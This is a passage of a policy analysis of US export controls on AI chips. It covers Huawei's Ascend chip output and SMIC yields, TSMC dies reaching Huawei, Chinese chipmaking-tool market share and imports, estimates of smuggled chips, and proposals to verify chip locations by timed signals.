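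The two vector steps also look too large. 8,704 is 8,192 + 512, which would fit a matrix unit that performs 8,192 operations per cycle and two vector units that perform 256 each. If this inference from the formula is right, one vector unit adds only about 3 per cent to a core's speed, or 10 trillion operations per second on a base of 320 trillion. The 910 would then have reached 330 trillion under the new counting, not 340 trillion.

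CSET's main point holds whichever way speed is counted. When both chips are counted the same way, the 910B is 18 to 21 per cent faster than the 910, not 25 per cent as advertised. The change in counting had a technical basis as well as a marketing benefit. CSET noted in a footnote that AI software could apparently use the 910B's vector units directly, but not the 910's.

### Why the newer chip has fewer cores

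CSET offered two explanations for the fall in active cores. Huawei might have kept all 32 cores in the design, with SMIC's yield so low that only 20 to 25 worked on a typical die. Or Huawei might have designed a smaller die with fewer cores, so that SMIC could fit more dies on each wafer.

CSET illustrated the second explanation with the 910's main die, which measures 31.25 by 14.6 millimetres, or about 456 square millimetres. About 120 of these fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer. Each core takes up 5.7 square millimetres, so removing six would shrink the die to about 422 square millimetres. A wafer would then hold 131 dies, 9 per cent more. CSET warned that this calculation was simplified because the 910B also had much more cache, which takes up space.

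Die photographs later showed that the 910B's die has 46 per cent more area than the 910's. It measures 21.32 by 31.22 millimetres, or about 665 square millimetres, and appears to have 25 cores, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*. CSIS estimates that only about 80 of these dies fit on a wafer, a third fewer than for the 910.

Huawei designed the die with 25 cores instead of 32, perhaps to make room for the cache, as CSET had also suggested. That reduction was therefore not a result of low yield, and it did not save wafer space. Low yield may still explain the models with 20 to 24 active cores, since a company can switch off a faulty core and sell the chip as a slower model.

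People in the industry provide better evidence of low yield. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites industry sources who said that about 20 per cent of SMIC's 910B dies, or 16 per wafer, were fully functional. The Financial Times reported 40 per cent in February 2025. CSIS's sources rejected that figure, and CSIS suggested that it might include dies that worked at reduced performance. For comparison, Nvidia's yield of defect-free dies was about 41.5 per cent when it moved to TSMC's 7-nanometre process in 2020.

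SMIC was processing about 20,000 7-nanometre wafers a month, which it also needed for Huawei's phone processors. The phone processors are smaller, so a random defect is less likely to hit any one of them, and SMIC's yield on them was 50 to 70 per cent. Phone chips are the clearest sign that SMIC can produce in volume. Huawei said in October 2026 that it had shipped more than 100 million products with its own Kirin processors since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* (2026).

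### The dies from TSMC

When CSET published its snapshot, it did not know that TSMC was again making dies for Huawei. Huawei had ordered them through intermediaries, which concealed that it was the customer. The orders continued into 2024, after BIS had told foundries what warning sign to look for in such designs.

Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) put the number above 2.9 million in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a report by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates that Huawei spent roughly $500 million on TSMC wafers through one company, Sophgo.

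Tom's Hardware disputed part of this account, saying that TSMC had made only the older 910 die for the intermediaries and that SMIC made both the 910B and its successor, the 910C. But Epoch AI cites a teardown that found TSMC dies in a 910C, which supports CSIS's account. Epoch AI also describes the 910C as two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. TSMC apparently made dies the same size as the 910B's, so it is less likely that the 910B's die is large because SMIC packs transistors less densely, as Tom's Hardware had suggested.

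SMIC would need about nine months to match the 2.9 million dies TSMC supplied, even if it made nothing else on that process. This assumes SMIC processes 20,000 wafers a month and gets 16 good dies from each, for a total of 320,000 good dies a month.

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. At one die for each 910B and two for each 910C, these chips contained about 2 million dies, or somewhat more if some of the 2024 chips were 910Cs. If a quarter of the chips failed during packaging, as CSIS's sources said of the 910C, Huawei would have needed about 2.6 million dies. TSMC's dies could have covered almost all of that. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, raises the possibility that SMIC made few or none of the 910B and 910C dies. Patel and colleagues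 think SMIC made some, but that Huawei's output of Ascend chips would have been much lower without TSMC's dies.

CSET treated the 910B's sales as evidence of what Huawei and SMIC could do without foreign foundries. That inference is now weak, because a 910B in a Chinese datacenter may contain a TSMC die. The number of active cores in chips sold from 2023 onwards is also weaker evidence of SMIC's yield than CSET thought.

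CSET's estimate of the delay holds up better. The 910B appeared in technical documents by October 2022, before the TSMC dies that these sources describe, so Huawei probably did redesign the chip for SMIC. If SMIC reached volume production only later, the controls delayed Huawei by more than the two years CSET estimated. CSET's view that SMIC had low yield and little capacity also looks stronger, since Huawei would have had less reason to deceive TSMC if SMIC could have met Huawei's needs.

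CSET misjudged Huawei's 910C chip. Huawei's documents first listed 50 cores and later only 24, so CSET concluded that Huawei had given up on doubling the 910B, possibly because of manufacturing problems. But the version that went on sale in volume has two dies.

### Do controls only delay China?

In July 2024, a month after the snapshot, Dohmen and Feldgoise wrote *The Limits of the China Chip Ban* for Foreign Affairs with Charles Kupchan, a professor of international affairs at Georgetown. Dohmen later cited it for the argument that export controls can delay China's progress but not prevent it. On this argument, the United States must therefore innovate faster, so that American companies have moved on by the time China reaches today's American technology.

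Dohmen (2025), speaking in a personal capacity, developed the argument in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, which advises Congress on China. Dohmen judged the controls separately against two goals.

Dohmen expected the controls to do little to slow China's military, which was their first goal. Most weapons use older chips that the rules do not cover. AI for surveillance and threat detection needs less computing than large language models. China's military could also meet most of its needs with weaker imported chips, domestic chips and smuggled ones.

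Dohmen thought it was too early to judge whether the controls had achieved the second goal, slowing Chinese AI in general. Chinese companies had stockpiled chips that would probably last a few years, and the controls would have their full effect only after that. Dohmen thought the controls on chipmaking tools were probably working better than those on chips, partly because Japan and the Netherlands had joined the tool controls.

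Dohmen also described how the controls help Chinese suppliers. Before 2022, Beijing wanted companies to buy from Chinese suppliers, but Chinese chip designers preferred TSMC and their customers preferred Nvidia. The controls removed those options, so the money went to domestic firms, which can spend it on research.

Dohmen recommended better open-source intelligence on Chinese technology and more money for American research, training and manufacturing. Dohmen also wanted Congress to make the Commerce Department plan for likely Chinese responses before issuing a new control, and check afterwards whether the control worked.

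Supporters of strict controls accept that the controls only cause delay, but think the delay can be long and valuable. CSIS blames many of the failures on loopholes and weak enforcement. BIS polices all U.S. dual-use exports on a budget of just under $200 million, and better enforcement might have stopped the TSMC orders. McGuire argues that the delay is growing. The best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's in 2025, and Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans imply they will be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. McGuire estimates that if the United States sold China 3 million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power that year than it could otherwise make until 2028 or 2029.

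Patel and colleagues make a similar case about HBM. They estimate that Huawei could produce more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with enough HBM, but only about 300,000 with Chinese supplies. They want the United States to extend the controls to CXMT, China's main HBM producer.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who argues for looser controls, told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls and that its Chinese competitors had since become "giants" (republished as *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, 2026). Eric Xu of Huawei says that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Both men have a commercial interest in these claims, but they describe the same mechanism as Dohmen.

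Software may matter most to Huawei's progress. AI developers have long preferred Nvidia partly because its programming tools, CUDA, are much more mature than Huawei's. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI lab, tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. Epoch AI thinks that as Chinese labs are pushed to use Ascend chips, they will find faults that Huawei can fix. Selling the labs Nvidia chips would slow that process.

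Huawei gained a larger share of the Chinese market while Nvidia, its main competitor, was largely shut out, so the gain does not show that Huawei can match Nvidia. Nvidia might not win the market back under looser rules. By the time President Trump allowed H200 sales, Beijing was encouraging companies to buy domestic chips, and its drive for self-sufficiency began before the controls. The disagreement is largely about how much a delay of a few years matters. CSIS expects those years to decide who first builds AI that matches human abilities across the board. If so, even a temporary delay could be decisive. If the competition lasts for decades, the money and experience that Huawei is gaining matter more.

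### Huawei's chips and output in 2026

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 varied widely. The U.S. Commerce Department expected all of China to produce 200,000 AI chips, while people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. Patel and colleagues called 200,000 far too low and estimated 805,000; Epoch AI later estimated 800,000. McGuire had used 800,000 as a deliberately high assumption and found that even this would give Huawei only about 5 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power.

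For 2026, Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million chips, the same number that Huawei expects to ship according to The Wall Street Journal. Epoch AI worked it out from the memory that Huawei could obtain:

| Chip | Memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM left from earlier stockpiling and smuggling | 430,000 |
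| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The figure for smuggled memory is highly speculative. Patel and colleagues had expected Huawei's output to fall in 2026, and they were roughly right about how many chips China could equip with its own HBM. Huawei avoided the fall mainly by designing the 950PR to work without HBM. The 950PR handles the first stage of a user's request, reading the prompt, which depends less on fast memory than later stages do.

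The Ascend 950 is slower on paper than the chip it replaces. It performs 1,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, about half as many as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. This gives it a TPP of 8,000, compared with 12,800 for two of the fastest 910B dies. Huawei reduced each die from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres, probably because it now depends much more on SMIC. If defects occur at random, a process that yields 20 per cent on the larger die would yield about 38 per cent on the smaller one, and each wafer would provide about twice as much working silicon. In 2024, CSET had suggested that Huawei was using this strategy for the 910B, but Huawei adopted it one generation later.

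Epoch AI estimates Huawei's total output for 2026 at the equivalent of 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's weaker software probably makes the real gap wider. If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, its output would stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

In September 2026 Huawei moved the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, forward by three quarters, to early 2027. It also admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026). Chinese developers still often train their models on U.S. chips, analysts said in ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026).

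## What chips and chipmaking tools still reached China?

SMIC needs chipmaking tools to produce Huawei's chips, and China still buys most of its tools from foreign companies. Debates about whether the controls stopped this trade often mix up three measures:

| Measure | What it counts | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded imports | Goods that pass through Chinese customs | How much China still buys abroad | Which company made a tool, which factory uses it, and anything smuggled |
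| Chinese toolmakers' market share | Their revenue as a share of world sales | Whether they are displacing foreign suppliers | How advanced their tools are, and why customers chose them |
| Smuggling estimates | Restricted chips that reached China without a licence | The rough size of the leak | The exact number |

The October 2022 rule required licences only for tools going to certain advanced factories. Most other sales remained legal, so high imports are not evidence of evasion.

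### Chinese toolmakers' share of the world market

In July 2025, CSET published *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive*, an analysis of data from its Supply Chain Explorer, a public database on the chip industry. Toolmakers report their revenue to the research firm TechInsights, which fills gaps with public information and modelling. CSET used these figures to calculate each country's share of world sales for each type of tool.

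CSET warned that market share is a lagging indicator and a poor guide to what a company can build. The market share data leave out tools that a conglomerate makes only for its own use. They also don't record where each sale took place, so they cannot show what Chinese factories bought.

Dohmen and Feldgoise added figures for 2025 in *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026). The two analyses together give this picture of Chinese firms' share:

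| Type of tool | What it does | Change, 2019–2024 | Position in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical mechanical planarization (CMP) | Flattens the wafer between steps | +8 points | 12.6% |
| Etch and clean | Cuts patterns into the wafer and removes residue | +6 points | 10.2% |
| Deposition | Coats the wafer with thin layers | +6 points | 9.8%, up 2.4 points in a year |
| Ion implanters | Shoot charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts | Fell | Up 2.8 points in a year |
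| Lithography | Projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer | Almost none | 0.2% |
| Test tools | Check finished chips | +5 points | Fell |
| Advanced packaging | Prepares chips for tight integration in one package | +4 points | Fell |

One or two companies account for most of the progress in each category. China's share of the CMP market rose from 1.5 per cent in 2022 to nearly 11 per cent in 2023, almost entirely because of Hwatsing, a company that grew out of research at Tsinghua University. NAURA's share of the market for physical vapour deposition, one way of coating a wafer, rose from 1 to 10 per cent.

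Some of Chinese firms' highest market shares are in small markets. Chinese and Japanese firms tied for first place in dry stripping tools, with 35 per cent each, but that market was worth only about $300 million in 2024. Chinese firms had just 11 per cent of the dry etching market, which was worth about $18.5 billion. That made their dry-etch sales roughly $2 billion, about 19 times their sales of dry stripping tools. The leading supplier of dry stripping tools, Mattson, is based in the United States, but a Chinese state investor bought it in 2016 and CSET counts its sales as Chinese.

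Chinese firms did worst in the tools that matter most for advanced chips. They had less than 1 per cent of the market for atomic layer deposition tools, which build up films one layer of atoms at a time. The Dutch supplier ASML and Japan's Nikon controlled the lithography market. China's main lithography company had reached a 4 per cent share in i-line machines, which make older types of chip.

CSET suggested in 2025 that gains in advanced packaging could make China an important player in that stage of production. China's loss of market share the following year is evidence against this, but only from a single year. Chinese firms' sales may also still have grown, just more slowly than the rest of the market.

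It is hard to tell how much of the growth came from export controls, because market shares cannot separate their effect from that of government subsidies. CSET thought the controls had "almost certainly" increased demand for Chinese tools, the same effect Dohmen described for chips. But CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points to a 2006 plan that called for self-sufficiency in chip technology, and to more than a decade of tax breaks, free land, grants and state investment for toolmakers.

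### Why imports and domestic sales both rose

China imported $49.2 billion of chipmaking tools in 2024 and a record $51.1 billion in 2025, by the count of Silverado (2026), a Washington think tank. Over the same years, Chinese factories were buying more from domestic suppliers:

| Source | Measure | Earlier | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIR, a research firm | Share of spending on tools for making chips | 10% (2021) | 21% |
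| MIR | Share of spending on tools for packaging and testing | 19% (2021) | 36% |
| Yole Group | Share of China's tool purchases | 8% (2021) | 23.2% |
| DIGITIMES | Share of tools installed in Chinese factories | 25% (2024) | 35% |

The MIR figures appear in 芯智讯's *国产化率四年翻倍，日本半导体设备巨头在华“失速”* (2026), the Yole figures in Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase*, and the DIGITIMES figures in Wang's *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (2026). DIGITIMES may have a higher figure because it counts machines, while MIR measures their monetary value. Chinese tools are often cheaper, and the analyst Charles Shi described a price war among domestic suppliers as a "race to the bottom", according to index.vn's *China's imports of semiconductor manufacturing equipment rise from Southeast Asia*.

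These percentages are much higher than CSET's because they measure Chinese firms' share of the Chinese market rather than the world market. China buys about 37 per cent of the world's chipmaking tools. If Chinese toolmakers supply 21 to 23 per cent of those tools and sell little abroad, they have about 8 per cent of the world market. This is within CSET's range, which runs from 0.2 per cent in lithography to 12.6 per cent in CMP.

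According to MIR, foreign suppliers' share of spending on chipmaking tools fell from 90 to 79 per cent between 2021 and 2025. Their sales would still have grown if total spending rose by more than 14 per cent over those four years. Silverado describes a rapid expansion of Chinese factories for "foundational" chips, the older types used in cars and appliances, which created business for both foreign and Chinese suppliers.

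This explanation does not work for 2025 alone. The industry association SEMI put total spending on chipmaking tools in China at $49.3 billion that year, slightly less than in 2024. Since spending was flat and the domestic share was growing, imports should have fallen. The combined sales of five large Japanese toolmakers to China did fall by 12 per cent in the financial year that ended in March 2026, the first such fall.

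Silverado's import figure is also higher than SEMI's figure for the whole Chinese market, which includes domestic tools, so the two must cover different goods. The international customs heading for chipmaking machines also covers parts and machines for making flat-panel displays, which may explain the gap. The 4 per cent rise in imports is therefore weak evidence that China became more dependent on foreign tools in 2025.

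Figures for individual countries need even more care, because customs officers record where a shipment came from, which may not be where the seller has its headquarters. KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* reports Nikkei Asia's analysis of Chinese customs data. In 2025, imports directly from the United States fell by more than 34 per cent to about $2 billion, the lowest since 2017. Imports from Singapore rose to $5.7 billion, and those from Malaysia more than doubled to $3.4 billion.

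American toolmakers have factories in Singapore and Malaysia. Three of them earned nearly $19 billion in China in their 2025 financial years, according to index.vn. Even if every machine shipped to China from those two countries was American, these shipments and direct shipments from the United States would total only $11.1 billion. The companies presumably earned the rest from maintenance and shipments from other countries, and their financial years don't match the calendar year. Counting only direct shipments would make it look as if the United States had almost left the Chinese market.

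The most important legal imports are probably lithography machines, since China makes so few of its own. In 2024, ASML sold most of its deep-ultraviolet immersion systems to China, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*. SMIC has used such machines to make 7-nanometre chips. The committee objected that the rules barred sales of the more advanced systems only to particular Chinese companies. It also found that the share of revenue from Chinese state-owned enterprises more than doubled between 2022 and 2024 at each toolmaker it examined.

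A proposed U.S. law, the MATCH Act, would push allies to restrict core machines and components together. Europe and Japan have not taken clear steps towards controls of similar scope.

### How many AI chips did smugglers bring in?

Customs data are much less useful for AI chips. The standard customs categories separate processors from memory but don't separate AI chips such as the H200 from ordinary processors, and many AI chips cross borders inside servers, which customs officers count as computers. Hong Kong's trade statistics are also separate from the mainland's. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in late 2026 because Beijing had not yet let them into the mainland. Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000.

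Customs figures do not identify smuggled chips, so researchers estimate their number from known cases. U.S. indictments and journalists have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together give a minimum. Researchers at Epoch AI and CNAS have built statistical models based on these cases. The main difficulty, as Feldgoise explained to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, is that nobody knows what fraction of smuggling goes undetected. The same cases would imply a true total twice the known total if half of smuggling goes undetected, and ten times the known total if 90 per cent does.

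Tavenner cites one estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 combined, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. For comparison, SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped about 1.3 million Ascend chips in those two years, most of them probably slower than the smuggled ones. The smuggling estimate does not include the TSMC dies that reached Huawei.

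An average of 225,000 chips a year is at least twice the top of the range that CNAS (2023) forecast. CNAS predicted that Chinese buyers could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year if they tried, and hoped that enforcement could keep the number to tens or hundreds, too few for even one AI lab.

Very little of what still reached China appears in public records. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement records and Southeast Asian trade data. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

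At the universities' average price of about $30,000 a chip, those shipments would contain about 440 chips. Adding the universities' purchases brings the total to about 500, or roughly one for every 900 chips in the larger estimate. C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume because it counted only chips that the documents named. The gap also shows how much the larger estimate depends on assumptions about undetected smuggling.

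The largest case that C4ADS examined was Megaspeed, the Singapore company that investigators suspected of selling remote access to Chinese customers. Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, and C4ADS found that its ultimate owners may have ties to China. The case may not involve smuggling. If the chips stayed in Southeast Asian datacenters, they are an example of the rented computing that BIS began to restrict in November 2026.

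BIS looks for smuggling using trade and licensing data, intelligence reports, tips from companies, voluntary disclosures and inspections abroad. Smuggling is hard to detect partly because a chip may pass from its designer to a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, usually without entering the United States. Feldgoise thinks that stopping all smuggling is impossible and that BIS should aim to break up the large rings. Congress raised the bureau's budget by 23 per cent for the 2026 financial year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. CNAS (2025) proposed that BIS also require companies to report every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip, and that chip designers add software that lets an owner prove a chip is outside China.

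### Can a chip prove where it is?

Feldgoise, Dohmen and their CSET colleague Kyle Miller assessed that last idea in *Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 report. They compared physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and three ways for a chip to report its position: by satellite, by the networks it connects to, or by how quickly it answers a signal. A good method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They judged that only physical inspections and the timed signal, which they call ping-based location verification, met all four conditions.

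The timed signal works because nothing travels faster than light. Suppose an owner says that a chip is in the Malaysian state of Johor:

1. A trusted server in nearby Singapore sends the chip a message.
2. The chip signs its reply with a secret cryptographic key, which identifies it.
3. The server measures how long the exchange took.

Light covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so:

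*maximum distance in kilometres = 300 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2*

If the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres from the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from a chip there would take more than 17 milliseconds. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, which lowers the 4-millisecond limit to 400 kilometres.

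A fast reply can rule out China, but a slow one does not prove that a chip is there, because a busy network also causes delays. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes the method as less precise than satellite positioning but harder to falsify. CSET puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). At that accuracy, the method can tell Malaysia from China but not Singapore from the nearest Malaysian city.

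CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of timed signals and physical inspections. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any of them. This does not mean that timed signals would catch most smuggled chips, and Feldgoise said that the method has "serious limitations". CSET recommends combining it with a small number of inspections, so that officials can visit sites where something looks wrong. It also wants BIS to let companies use any method that meets the four conditions.

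IAPS estimated in 2024 that a location-verification system of this kind would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. At $30,000 a chip, $1 million buys about 33 chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Nvidia's newer chips already have the signing feature and that developers have demonstrated the method on H100s.

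Using timed signals to locate a chip depends on the chip's key staying secret. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip might extract the key, and propose identifying chips by small differences in their hardware instead. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that timed signals also give little information while a chip is in transit or in a warehouse. If a chip never responds, officials have reason to be suspicious, but they still have to find it.

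Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale and that a chip's location reveals too little about who uses it. A chip in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The first objection is less convincing for a system that only needs occasional signals to confirm that a chip is not in China. The second is correct, and regulators would need know-your-customer rules to address it.

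Chipmakers have opposed the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location verification. Nvidia says it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, says the bill does not require any mechanism that could hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch.

Nvidia has nevertheless begun introducing its own location checks. In November 2026 it said it would require them from "neoclouds", cloud providers that specialise in AI chips, outside the United States. Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia had not said when the requirement would begin. By then the company's tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, covered 100,000 chips.
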